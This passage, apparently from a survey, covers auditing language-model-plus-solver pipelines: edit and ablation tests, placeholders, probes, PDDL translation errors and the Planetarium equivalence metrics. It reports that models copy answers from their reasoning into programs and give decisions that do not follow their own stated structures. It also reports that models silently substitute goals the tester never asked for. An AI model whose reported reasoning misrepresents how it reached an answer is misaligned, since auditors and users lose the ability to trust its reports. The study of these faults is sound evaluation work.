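An auditor can also edit the formal input and check whether the answer changes as it should. In Ana's original problem, deleting the line about her appointment should change Z3's verdict from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable". If the verdict stays the same, another line in the file is forcing it. If the verdict changes, the model's report should change too, as in the test with a replaced verdict. The auditor has to choose an edit that changes the correct answer. Shortening Ana's appointment by ten minutes wouldn't work, because a correct translation would still be unsatisfiable.

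Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on 12 models without solvers. Each model wrote an intermediate structure, such as a checklist for grading a chemistry answer, and then a decision that followed from the structure by a fixed rule. Write M for the structure, C(M) for the decision it implies and Y for the model's decision. The researchers edited M to get M\*, asked for a new decision Y\*, and measured

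Δ = the share of cases in which Y = C(M) but Y\* ≠ C(M\*).

Δ is the share of cases in which the decision matched the structure at first but did not follow the edit. It averaged about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four datasets. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on a task that involved tracing a short program. Its answer matched its trace in 74% of cases before the edit, but matched both before and after in only 16%. The model could probably work out the program's output from the code without the trace.

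Somov and colleagues report that most of the problem disappeared when a tool derived the decision from the structure. This supports Huang and Deng's recommendation to have a program compute the conclusion.

Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. An auditor who plants only errors may therefore overestimate how often the model would follow a correction.

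### Hiding the facts from the model

A developer can prevent a model from copying most answers into its program by withholding the values it would need to work them out. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and durations in calendar and meeting problems with placeholders. The model might read that Person2 has a meeting from T4 to T6, but the numbers in the placeholders don't indicate the order of the times. It writes a program using these placeholders, and the program receives the real values only when it runs.

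With two models, this cut the amount of solving in the traces by 97%, from 2,820 tokens (word fragments) per problem to 78. Accuracy did not fall, and it rose from 66% to 82% for GPT-OSS-120B writing Python for the meeting problems, partly because the programs no longer contained wrong answers from the trace.

Warnings in the prompt worked less well. They reduced solving by about a quarter and almost eliminated hardcoded programs for the meeting problems. But many programs still followed an order of visits that the model had chosen in its trace, which is harder to spot than a printed answer.

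Placeholders also give the auditor a better test, because one program can run on many sets of values with known answers. But they work only for problems whose values separate cleanly from their structure. In the key problem, the wording contains the facts, so placeholders would hide little.

### Removing a component: AlphaGeometry

Another test is to remove the model or the solver and measure how much performance drops. AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system for olympiad geometry, is a useful case because its solver can work without the model. The solver is a symbolic engine that derives new facts about a figure from fixed rules and algebra. When it gets stuck, a language model proposes an extra point, such as a midpoint, and the engine tries again.

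The model here contributes part of the solution. This is legitimate and doesn't weaken the proof the way an added axiom would. Two points always have a midpoint, so adding one assumes nothing new about the figure.

Researchers have tested AlphaGeometry and later systems on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system without any neural network. *GenesisGeo* (2025) applied that system's method of choosing points to other engines, including AlphaGeometry2's.

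| Engine | What chooses the extra points | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's | Nothing | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's | Fixed rules written by its developers | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's | Its language model | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' | Random choice | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' | Rules that favor points on several lines or circles | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2's | Rules like those of Duan and colleagues | 25 |

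The figure of 14 comes secondhand from a report in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated research. Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, which would make its score 24.

AlphaGeometry thus solves 10 or 11 fewer problems without its language model. Duan and colleagues' system did as well with random points, so this drop doesn't show that the problems needed a neural network's insight. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their engine is about 20 times faster and can handle two names for the same point. Still, AlphaGeometry2's engine also reached 25 with mechanically chosen points. The engine needed extra points, but they didn't have to come from a language model. An auditor should therefore test a pipeline with a component replaced by a simple substitute, as well as with the component removed.

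The engine can also be replaced to some extent. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that an older algebraic method solved 15 of the 30 problems alone and 21 when combined with the type of engine AlphaGeometry uses, both without a language model. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2's language models could write full proofs as well as propose points. A removal test on one version of a system may therefore not show how the next version divides the work.

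In a translation pipeline, the usual test is to remove the solver and have the same model answer directly. The auditor should keep everything else equal. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) compares direct answers with Python and Z3 programs, but lets the model rewrite a failed program up to five times, so any advantage of the programs could come partly from the retries.

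A removal test also measures only the solver's average effect. Even if accuracy falls by 20 points without the solver, the model may still have written the answer into any particular file.

### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor might be able to look inside the model to see whether it has the answer before it starts translating. No published study appears to have done this for a pipeline with a solver, and Kim and colleagues mention it only as future work. Researchers have, however, looked for answers inside models that solve problems by themselves.

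The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a value from the model's internal activations. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) discusses an earlier study that used probes on problems with an intermediate result and a final answer. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe read the intermediate result correctly 51% of the time and the final answer 18% of the time. While the model was writing its reasoning, the figures were 95% to 100%, which suggests that it mostly computed the answers as it wrote. The newer paper repeated the measurement taken before the reasoning and got 64% and 32%, but found that the written reasoning did not use the early value.

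*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites studies in which probes found the correct answer in a model's activations while the model was writing a wrong one.

For a solver pipeline, a successful probe would show that the answer was available to the model when it wrote the formal input, but not that the model used it. To test whether it did, researchers would have to alter the model's activations and see whether the formal input changed. Both experiments require access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial products rarely have. Auditors can also lack access to the model's full written reasoning. Amonkar and colleagues left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because their providers return at most a summary of it.

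## What errors does the model make when it writes the formal input?

The model can get a fact, a rule, a constraint or the goal wrong. The solver may then reject the input, find no solution, or return a correct solution to a different problem. Which of these happens largely determines whether anyone notices the mistake.

When a solver rejects the input, it prints an error message, and the pipeline can prompt the model again. The other two responses produce no error message, so the mistakes behind them are silent errors. A missing solution may look suspicious if the user knows that one exists, as with a few blocks that anyone could restack by hand. But for Ana's meeting, "no slot" is a believable answer, and the user would probably accept it. When the solver returns a solution to a different problem, nothing looks wrong until somebody acts on it.

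The same mistake can have different effects in different solvers. "Green people are blue" is about all green people, so its formula needs the quantifier ∀, "for all". *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) counts a missing ∀ as a syntax error that causes a parsing failure. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the same omission in a pipeline that uses the theorem prover Vampire. There, the rule stays in the file but never applies to anyone.

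### Four edits to the block problem

Problem P1 from LLM+P can produce all three responses. From the table up, the blocks are b1, b2, b4, b3 and b5, and the goal is to have b1 on b2, b4 on b1 and b3 on b5. UMBC's *PDDL and the Blocks World*, a set of course slides, defines the four possible actions with the same predicate names as LLM+P:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Stops being true |
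|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is clear and on the table, arm is empty | Arm holds x | x is clear and on the table, arm is empty |
| put-down x | Arm holds x | x is clear and on the table, arm is empty | Arm holds x |
| unstack x y | x is clear and on y, arm is empty | Arm holds x, y is clear | x is clear and on y, arm is empty |
| stack x y | Arm holds x, y is clear | x is clear and on y, arm is empty | Arm holds x, y is clear |

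Each of the following edits changes one fact in the faithful problem file.

| Edit | Planner's response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `(empty)` replaces `(arm-empty)` | Rejects the file, if it checks names | Error message |
| `(on-table b1)` is missing | Finds no plan | A solvable task looks impossible |
| `(on b5 b3)` replaces `(on b3 b5)` in the goal | Returns 14 actions | The plan works but builds the wrong arrangement |
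| `(clear b3)` is added to the starting facts | Returns 10 actions | The plan is valid for the file but fails with real blocks |

A model may write `(empty)` in the problem file when the domain file declares the predicate as `arm-empty`. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues describe a program that catches such names before the planner runs. It also checks that the problem file declares every object and gives each predicate the right number of arguments. Without a check like this, a planner might keep `(empty)` as a fact that no action uses and find no plan because `(arm-empty)` is missing. These names are easy to get wrong because they vary between copies of the same domain. A copy from Chalmers, a Swedish university, uses `handempty` and `ontable` instead.

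GPT-4's first file for P1 omits `(on-table b1)`, so the arm can never lift b1. No action can add the missing fact, because the arm would already have to be holding b1 to put it down. The planner therefore correctly reports that the file has no solution.

People make these mistakes too. One problem file in the UMBC slides has `ontable` where the domain has `on-table`. Another omits the fact that block A is on the table, but the plan shown next to it picks A up. A planner could not have produced that plan from the file as printed.

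With b5 and b3 reversed in the goal, the shortest plan has 14 actions, two more than for the real goal:

```
unstack b5 b3    put-down b5
unstack b3 b4    put-down b3
pick-up b5       stack b5 b3
unstack b4 b2    put-down b4
unstack b2 b1    put-down b2
pick-up b1       stack b1 b2
pick-up b4       stack b4 b1
```

Every precondition holds, and a robot could carry out the plan. The robot would take b5 off b3 to reach the blocks underneath, then put b5 back on b3, although the user wanted b3 on b5.

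The false fact that b3 is clear gives a shorter plan, because the planner no longer has to move b5 out of the way:

```
unstack b3 b4    stack b3 b5
unstack b4 b2    put-down b4
unstack b2 b1    put-down b2
pick-up b1       stack b1 b2
pick-up b4       stack b4 b1
```

A validator that steps through this plan with the same file will accept it. The first action's preconditions hold because the file lists b3 as clear and on b4, and the arm as empty. The second action's preconditions hold because the arm is then holding b3 and b5 is clear. After the second action, the validator's list contains both "b3 on b5" and "b5 on b3", which is impossible for real blocks. No later precondition depends on this contradiction, and all three goal facts hold at the end. On a real table, the plan fails at the first action because b5 is on top of b3.

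The planner's settings affect whether this error does any harm. The original 12-action plan is also valid for the faulty file, since an extra fact cannot break a precondition in this domain. A planner that doesn't guarantee the shortest plan might return that plan, which would work. One that does will always return a 10-action plan, and every 10-action plan leaves b5 where it is and fails.

### Kinds of translation error

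The table gives one example of each common error.

| Error | The text | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | The key is in the drawer or the coat. | x and y |
| Wrong quantifier | Some rooms are free. | ∀x (Room(x) → Free(x)), "every room is free" |
| Wrong direction | If the light is on, the room is in use. | InUse → LightOn |
| Wrong scope | If anyone objects, the vote is off. | (∀x Objects(x)) → Off, "if everyone objects" |
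| Wrong argument order | b3 should be on b5. | `(on b5 b3)` |
| One concept under two names | Ana likes tea. Whoever likes tea gets a cup. | Likes(ana, tea), but Like(x, tea) in the rule |
| Dropped condition | Every manager has a badge. | ∀x Badge(x), "everyone has a badge" |
| Dropped premise | b1 is on the table. | Nothing |
| Invented premise | Nothing | `(clear b3)` |
| Contradictory premises | The key is not in the drawer. | not x, but x in another line |
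| Missing constraint | The meeting has to end by 12:00. | Only s ≥ 9 |
| Extra constraint | The meeting can start at 9:00 or later. | s = 9 |
| Misstated objective | Use as few recharges as possible. | A goal, but no instruction to minimize |

Much of this list comes from Kim and colleagues, who drew partly on a 2008 study of about 604,000 wrong translations by students. The students translated one sentence at a time. Kim and colleagues added errors that arise when a model writes a whole set of premises, such as inventing a premise, omitting one or writing two that contradict each other. A conclusion stated as an axiom, as in the file about the key, is an extreme case of an invented premise.

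An auditor can often work out which verdicts an error puts in doubt. Let F be the faithful formula and G the formula the model wrote. G is too weak if it allows every solution of F and some others, and too strong if it allows only some of F's solutions.

| | Verdict "satisfiable" | Verdict "unsatisfiable" |
|---|---|---|
| G is too weak | May be wrong for F | Right for F |
| G is too strong | Right for F, and so are the values | May be wrong for F |

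In the scheduling example, leaving out Ana's appointment makes the formula too weak, and adding s = 9 makes it too strong. In the blocks domain, leaving out a true starting fact can only remove plans, and adding a false one can only create them. Some errors, such as a reversed "if" or a goal with two blocks swapped, add some solutions and remove others, so neither verdict is reliable.

Premises that are too strong can let a solver produce proofs that should not exist. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) gives the example of the axiom "all animals are mammals". With that axiom, a prover can show that a dog is a mammal because it is an animal, but it can also show that a frog is a mammal. The conclusion about the dog is true, so checking only the final answer would not reveal the error.

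Contradictory premises are the extreme case, because anything follows from them. They can result from a single wrong connective. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that models sometimes translate "or" as "and". Suppose the user says that the key is in the drawer or the coat and that it is not in the drawer, and the model writes:

(x and y) and not x

The first part makes x true, so "x or z" is true for any z, including "the key is in the car". The second part makes x false, so z must be true. A solver would therefore confirm that the key is in the car, and it would also confirm that the key is *not* in the car. It would still answer correctly about the coat, which is the only thing the user is likely to ask about.

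A person can see that b3 is not clear if b5 is on it, but the planner's domain file contains no rule connecting the two facts. The planner only checks each precondition against its list of facts, so the contradiction allows one impossible action instead of making every goal reachable at once.

Using two names for one concept usually has the same effect as dropping a premise. In an example from *Beyond Correctness*, a model translated "referee observer" with different predicates within one problem. *LOGICPO* (2025) gives an example in which Susan flies to LaGuardia, and departure and arrival can't be at the same airport, so she does not fly from LaGuardia. But if the model writes `FliesTo` for Susan's trip and `ArrivesAt` in the rule, the prover can't connect them and returns "uncertain". If "uncertain" is a permitted answer, this looks like an ordinary result.

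A misstated objective is hard to notice because the plan still reaches the goal. Rosa and colleagues describe a request for a planetary rover to collect a soil sample, send the data to a lander and minimize the number of recharges. The model's file had the right goal but no instruction to minimize anything. A planner could return a plan with unnecessary recharges, and a validator would still accept it. A language model that compared the file with the request also accepted the file.

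### Unstated assumptions and ambiguity

Some differences between text and formula are not clear mistakes, because the text leaves a detail unspecified. P1 does not specify where b2 should go. With the goal translated strictly, the planner can put b2 on the table and build two towers, or put b2 on b3 and build a single tower of all five blocks. Both take 12 actions. A user who pictured two towers may be surprised to get one. A more generous translation would add `(on-table b2)` to the goal, but that would rule out a result that the request allows.

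The UMBC slides omit the same kind of fact from the goal of a three-block puzzle. The goal is A on B and B on C, with a comment that the domain's rules will force C onto the table. This is right because there is no fourth block for C to rest on. The same reasoning would fail in P1, where b2 can rest on b3.

A strict translation can also omit facts that every reader supplies without noticing. The formulas about Harry and "Walden" omitted the fact that Harry is a person, which changed the verdict. A generous translation supplies such facts but may add something the user would dispute. Kim and colleagues treat the axioms GPT-5 added during its proofs as less clear-cut cases when they state common knowledge or invented facts than when they state the conclusion itself, because such facts supply steps that the text leaves implicit.

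Instructions to the model can discourage additions to the description while also requiring some. In their prompt, Rosa and colleagues tell the model to use only the natural-language description and not to add requirements that the description doesn't imply. They also ask for implied facts such as `(arm-empty)`, and for a problem that a planner can solve. When a description is incomplete, the model should choose the "most literal and canonical interpretation". Two careful people could apply these rules differently, so an auditor needs to know which assumptions a pipeline's developers permit before judging whether a file is faithful.

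The word "or" is a common source of translation errors. Yu and colleagues count it as an error when a model writes an ordinary "or", which allows both options, where the reference formula has an exclusive "or", which allows only one. Choosing the right one requires knowledge of the situation being described. Suppose the key is in the drawer or the coat, and the user then finds it in the drawer. A person would conclude that it isn't in the coat, because a key can't be in two places, but the formula "x or y" doesn't rule that out. If a job requires a degree or three years' experience, however, the exclusive version would wrongly reject an applicant who has both.

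Sometimes no single translation is correct. "Every nurse must attend a training session" has two readings:

```
∀x (Nurse(x) → ∃y (Session(y) ∧ Attends(x, y)))
∃y (Session(y) ∧ ∀x (Nurse(x) → Attends(x, y)))
```

In the upper formula, each nurse attends some session, and different nurses may attend different ones. In the lower formula, all nurses attend the same session. If no room is large enough for everyone, the lower formula may be unsatisfiable while the upper one has a solution. The verdict then depends on a choice the model made without telling the user.

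Rosa and colleagues instruct their reviewing model to accept a file if it matches one reasonable literal reading. This avoids false alarms, but the user may have meant another reading. A pipeline can ask the user which reading they meant, or state in the report which one it used.

### Misreading the text or misusing the formal language

A wrong formula can come from a misunderstanding of the text or from poor command of the notation. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, had two Lean experts analyze 100 mathematical statements that models had translated into Lean. The experts' most common error types fall into two groups:

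| Misunderstanding the natural language | Misaligning it with the formal language |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding what the problem means | Choosing the wrong Lean object for a concept |
| Omitting or wrongly adding a concept | Getting the logical structure wrong, such as writing "if" for "if and only if" |
| Omitting or wrongly adding a condition or conclusion | Giving a variable the wrong type, or none |

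Wu and colleagues illustrate both groups with a word problem. Victoria needs at least 550 donuts, which come only in dozens at $7.49 per dozen, and the minimum cost is $344.54. Claude 4 understood the problem but called a function, `Nat.ceil_div`, that doesn't exist in Lean 4. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model trained for such translations, wrote a condition that amounts to this:

cost = n × 7.49, where n is a multiple of 12 and n ≥ 550

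Here n counts donuts, so the formula charges $7.49 for each donut instead of each dozen. The smallest possible n is 552, which would make the cost $4,134.48. The model also failed to declare the cost as a real number, which caused a type error. A repair loop would use the error message to fix the type, but the cost would still be wrong.

This example suggests that solvers catch misuse of the language more readily than misreadings of the problem. Some misuse still goes uncaught, because a formula can be valid and mean something the model did not intend. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a problem doesn't specify what kind of number a quantity is and the model declares it as a natural number, Lean will accept the file and apply the wrong subtraction rule.

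Wu and colleagues' grouping also depends on guesses about what the model understood. They classify a missing condition as a misunderstanding of the text, but a model could understand a condition and still leave it out. They classify writing "if" instead of "if and only if" as a problem with the formal language, although the model might have misread the sentence.

*A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) examined 771 well-formed but wrong formulas from T5-Base, a small translation model, and had GPT-4o label the main fault in each. In 81.8% of them, the fault was a wrong number of quantifiers or a wrong predicate name. The paper interprets these errors as fundamental misreadings of the text. This is less convincing when the wrong name is, for example, `loudly` instead of `loud`, because a model that chooses its own names could use either consistently without changing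 the meaning.

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same kinds of problem with and without a solver. On ProverQA, a set of logic problems, the model was right 78.5% of the time when it answered directly, but the pipeline was right only 53.3% of the time when the model wrote formulas for Vampire. So in at least 25% of cases, the model gave the right answer directly but failed through its formulas. Lucky guesses could explain some of these, but the model probably understood many texts that it translated badly. The gap was 22 points on ProofWriter and 16 on ProntoQA, another set of logic problems.

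They also trained models with short general instructions, such as to write an exclusive "or" with its own symbol or to use one name per concept. In seven of eight experiments on datasets that the models had not trained on, this worked better than training with correct formulas. General advice about notation can't explain what any particular text means, so this result also suggests that many of the original errors were errors of notation.

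Stronger models may make a different mix of errors. Even with Qwen3-1.7B, ProntoQA had the fewest formatting problems and the most well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. As models learn the notation, these formulas, which a solver cannot detect as wrong, may make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

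## How often is the formal input wrong, and on which problems?

The error rate depends on the measure, the model and how much it has to write. In 2024, nearly all of GPT-4o's planning files had a solution, but only a quarter described the intended problem. Models from 2026 get more than 90% right on a small sample of similar problems. They do much worse when they have to write the rules of an unfamiliar domain.

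### What the measures count

| Measure | What it counts | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | Inputs that follow the grammar of the notation | Ignores meaning |
| Solve rate | Inputs for which the solver finds a solution | Accepts a solvable version of the wrong problem |
| Structural match | Inputs with the same facts as a reference, apart from object names and order | Rejects correct inputs written in another way |
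| Equivalence | Inputs that state the same problem as a reference | Repeats any mistake in the reference |
| Accuracy among inputs that run | Right answers as a share of the inputs the solver processed | Leaves out rejected inputs and counts lucky answers as right |

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Thus 69.6% of the files had a solution but failed the comparison, and these made up 93% of GPT-4o's errors (69.6/75.2).

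The solve rate can also be too strict. If a user asks for something impossible, a faithful file has no solution.

A worse pipeline can have higher accuracy among the inputs that run. Suppose one pipeline produces 40 runnable inputs for 100 questions, and 36 of them give the right answer. Another produces 95, and 76 give the right answer. The first pipeline's accuracy among runnable inputs is 90% and the second's is 80%, although the second answers more than twice as many questions correctly.

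In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) ran Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a laptop with 120 puzzles about putting three, five or seven objects in order. The model wrote constraints such as "x comes before y", and a solver looked for an order that met them. In the basic pipeline, 73 of the 120 inputs ran (60.8%). Of those, 33 gave the right answer and 40 gave a wrong one. Accuracy was therefore 45% among inputs that ran, but 27.5% across all the puzzles.

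### How Planetarium decides whether two files are equivalent

Comparing the text of two files doesn't work, because many different files can state the same problem. In the five-block problem P1, the goal is to have b1 on b2, b4 on b1 and b3 on b5. If a model adds either `(arm-empty)` or `(on-table b2)` to this goal, a text comparison would find one extra line, but only `(on-table b2)` changes the problem. It rules out putting b2 on b3, which the original goal allows. Adding `(arm-empty)` doesn't change the problem because once the three goal facts hold, every block is on or under another block, so the arm can't be holding any of them.

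Testing solvability doesn't work either, because the planner can solve both versions. It would even accept a file whose only goal is to have b5 on b3. That is already true at the start, so the planner would return an empty plan.

Zuo and colleagues therefore compare what the files mean. They assume that both files use the same domain file. Write s₀ and G for the starting state and the set of goal states in one file, and s₀′ and G′ for those in the other. The problems are equivalent if there is a one-to-one renaming of objects, *r*, such that

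r(s₀) = s₀′ and r(G) = G′

G contains complete states, not just the facts listed in the goal. In P1, `(arm-empty)` is already true in every state in G, so it makes no difference.

Their program checks the definition in four steps:

1. It turns each file into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. Lines connect each fact to its objects, and labels record the predicate, the order of the objects, and whether the fact belongs to the starting state or the goal. `(on b3 b5)` and `(on b5 b3)` therefore produce different labels.
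2. It settles the easy cases. The files are not equivalent if they have different numbers of objects or if no renaming makes their starting states match. They are equivalent if the whole graphs already match.
3. In the remaining cases, it adds to each goal every fact that must hold in all reachable goal states. For P1, it would add `(arm-empty)` but not `(on-table b2)`.
4. It looks for a renaming that makes the completed graphs match.

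Some requests, such as "make a tower of height 3", don't specify which objects to use. For these, the program compares the starting states and the goals separately, so a file can use any three blocks for the tower.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the procedure agrees with their definition, and a comparison takes 12 milliseconds on average. But the third step requires knowledge of the domain, and they wrote efficient versions of it only for Blocks World, Gripper (a robot carrying balls between rooms) and a simplified Floor Tile. An auditor working in another domain would have to write this step first or use a weaker measure.

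### Planetarium results from 2024 to 2026

The dataset contains 145,918 descriptions with reference files, all generated from handwritten templates. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarize the arrangement, for example by saying that all the blocks are in one tower. In the 2024 test, models received the description and the domain file but no worked example. Training on the dataset raised Gemma 2 27B, an open model, to 34.2% correct, the best result in the study.

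Some of GPT-4o's errors may have been harmless to a user. Zuo and colleagues found that models often declared types for objects although the Blocks World and Gripper domain files had none, and that accuracy rose considerably when the comparison ignored types. Labeling b1 as a block, for example, doesn't change its position. The 24.8% therefore probably underestimates how often GPT-4o understood the task, though a planner might still reject a file that uses types the domain file doesn't define.

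Most recently, Rosa and colleagues applied the same equivalence test to 60 problems from Planetarium. Each model could repair its file at most twice. All figures are percentages, and the solvable and structural figures are for the final files.

| Model | Worked example | Solvable | Equivalent, first attempt | Equivalent, final | Structural match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 65.0 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
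| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 83.3 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 100 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 100 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 100 | 98.3 | 100 | 96.7 |

The 2026 sample may have been easier than the original test. Its problems and similar ones from another benchmark averaged about 18 facts each, while fewer than 3% of the problems in the full Planetarium dataset have 20 facts or fewer. But GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, got only 18.3% of the sample right on its first attempt without an example, which is below GPT-4o's result in 2024. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the newer models rather than from easier problems.

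When given no example, GPT-5.5 wrote four files out of 59 that were not equivalent to the reference. All four had passed every check in the pipeline, including plan validation and a review by a language model.

Structural matching can understate correctness. When Claude Opus 4.7 was given no example, all of its final files were equivalent to the reference, but only 76.7% matched it structurally.

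Rosa and colleagues had no equivalence test for the depot, logistics and satellite problems from AutoPlanBench, a benchmark that generates descriptions from planning files, so they measured structural matches instead. GPT-5.5's match rate rose from 66.7% to 98.3% when it saw one worked example. The example probably taught it the conventions used in the reference files, so many of the earlier mismatches may have been harmless.

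The uncertainty is greatest for PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with durations and numerical quantities. The pipeline accepted 93% to 100% of the newer models' files, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. The share of faithful files could be anywhere between those figures. Acceptance is weak evidence because it relies partly on a reviewing model that agreed with human inspection in only 13 of 24 cases. Some mismatches were real errors, since Rosa and colleagues list missing optimization instructions and missing starting quantities among the typical failures.

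### Translating only the goal

Models make fewer mistakes when they have less to write. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) studies a pipeline for testing video games. An expert writes the domain file once, software reads the starting state from the game, and the model translates only the tester's goal.

Employees of the researchers' company wrote 90 goals for eight domains. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and had not seen the domain files. The available predicates and objects were enough to express 45 of the goals in PDDL. For the other 45, the correct response was to explain that the goal could not be expressed. If a translated goal didn't exactly match a reference, a PDDL expert judged whether it was right.

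Six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, responded correctly to between 92% and 96% of the goals. Only one of the 540 responses had invalid syntax.

More than half of the errors were goals written for requests that PDDL couldn't express, which happened in 18 of 270 responses to such requests (6.7%). The planner then works toward a goal the tester never asked for, and its output doesn't show that the goal was changed. The reported totals imply that only about five of the 270 responses to expressible requests were wrong translations.

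An earlier version of the prompt produced many more of these substitutions. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might not be expressible. An auditor should therefore check whether the prompt allows the model to decline, and include some goals that cannot be expressed in the test set, because a benchmark without them would have missed the most common error in this study.

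### Writing the rules of a domain

Error rates are much higher when the model writes the actions in the domain file. For *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues created 24 new domains by hand so that models could not have memorized them. Nine models wrote the preconditions and effects of each domain's actions, given its types, its predicates and a description of the actions. They could correct syntax errors up to three times.

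On average, 94% of the easy domains, 89% of the medium ones and 71% of the hard ones parsed when the models wrote one action at a time and could revise earlier ones. The descriptions they worked from summarized each action in one line.

To test whether the model's rules meant the same as the reference rules, the researchers had a planner generate up to 100 plans from each set for each of two problems per domain. They counted the two sets as equivalent if every plan generated from either one was also valid under the other. The planner could handle only the 16 easy and medium domains. GPT-5-mini did best, producing equivalent rules for 5 of the 16.

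This test is demanding, because one missing precondition can make a whole domain fail. It could also pass a faulty domain if none of the generated plans used the faulty rule. But a low score still matters in practice, because a domain file serves many requests and a mistake in it may affect the plan for any of them.

The test on the eight hard domains compared single plans on four problems per domain. GPT-OSS-120B did best. On 34.4% of the problems, its plan worked under the reference rules and the reference plan worked under its rules. Across the models, the most common fault was rules that allowed too much, usually because the model had left out a precondition. In these cases the reference plan worked under the model's rules, but the model's own plan broke the reference rules. A planner that searches for short plans is likely to use such a gap, as it did in P1, where the false fact `(clear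 b3)` let it skip two actions.

Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, also found preconditions harder than effects. They tested nine models on about 100 domains and measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model leaves out facts or adds wrong ones. In the pipeline that wrote each action separately, the average after corrections was 64 for preconditions and 70 for effects. They think this is because texts usually state what an action does but leave its conditions implicit. For example, "Put b3 on b5" gives the result, but the reader has to supply the condition that nothing else is on b5.

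The system by Musumeci and colleagues fits this pattern. Every plan was valid under the generated rules, but only 73% worked under the true ones. The share that worked was 90% in Barman and Grippers, 85% in Termes, 75% in Floortile and 35% in Storage. The 73% was measured after the system had revised its rules using feedback from the simulator. All of these results came from one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on well-known domains. Each problem was tested with only one plan, so the results can't be compared directly with the 5 of 16 new domains that passed a test with many plans.

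### Why a stronger model can leave a larger share of errors silent

Weaker models often fail because they write formal inputs that break the solver's syntax rules. Xu and colleagues classified the errors of a system that chooses among four solvers. With three small open models, 60% to 80% of the errors were syntax errors. These were also the largest group for DeepSeek-V3.1, a much bigger open model. GPT-4o rarely made syntax errors, and most of its errors were what the researchers call semantic.

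The small models had trouble mainly with the notation. Qwen-2.5-7B chose the right solver for 97.7% of the problems, but the pipeline answered only 12.6% correctly. After the model was trained on about 5,000 examples translated by GPT-4o, the pipeline answered 50.1% correctly. The pattern was similar in the contract study, where only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no invalid Z3 programs left after repairs.

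A stronger model can make fewer silent errors even though a larger share of its errors are silent. Suppose a weak model writes 100 inputs, of which the solver rejects 50 and another 10 are silently wrong. Silent errors are then 17% of its errors (10/60). If a stronger model also writes 100 inputs, and the solver rejects 2 and another 6 are silently wrong, silent errors are 75% of its errors (6/8).

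The stronger model is clearly better for the user, because only 6% of the answers that come from the solver are wrong (6/98), compared with 20% (10/50) for the weaker model. But the error log is now less useful to an auditor, because most of the remaining mistakes don't appear in it. A developer who sees rejections fall from 50 to 2 might conclude that the translation is 25 times better, when silent errors have fallen only from 10 to 6.

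Repairing only a file's syntax can increase the number of silent errors, because any mistake in the file's meaning then reaches the solver.

Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu observed a related shift among errors that a checker can detect. In the pipeline that wrote one action at a time, three rounds of correction reduced syntax errors from 175 to 43 and undeclared or conflicting names from 105 to 10. Errors such as giving a predicate the wrong type of object rose from 35 to 40. These errors grew from 11% to 43% of all detected errors because the others were easier to repair.

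The researchers call these type errors "semantic", although the checker prints a message for each one. Xu and colleagues use the same word for every wrong answer that doesn't fit their other categories, including answers where the model misread the solver's output. An auditor therefore can't compare rates of "semantic errors" between papers without reading each paper's definition.

Fixed rules can correct some silent errors. Ramírez and Alvarez added a program that compares each constraint with the passage the model quoted as its source and repairs certain faults, such as a reversed "before". With the same translation prompt, 98.3% of Qwen3-4B's inputs then ran and 93.3% of the answers were right. About six wrong answers remained among the inputs that ran, down from 40. The puzzles suited this method because the researchers had selected ones their notation could express. On puzzles with constraints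 between groups of objects, another small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, still failed badly.

### Errors in files that people write

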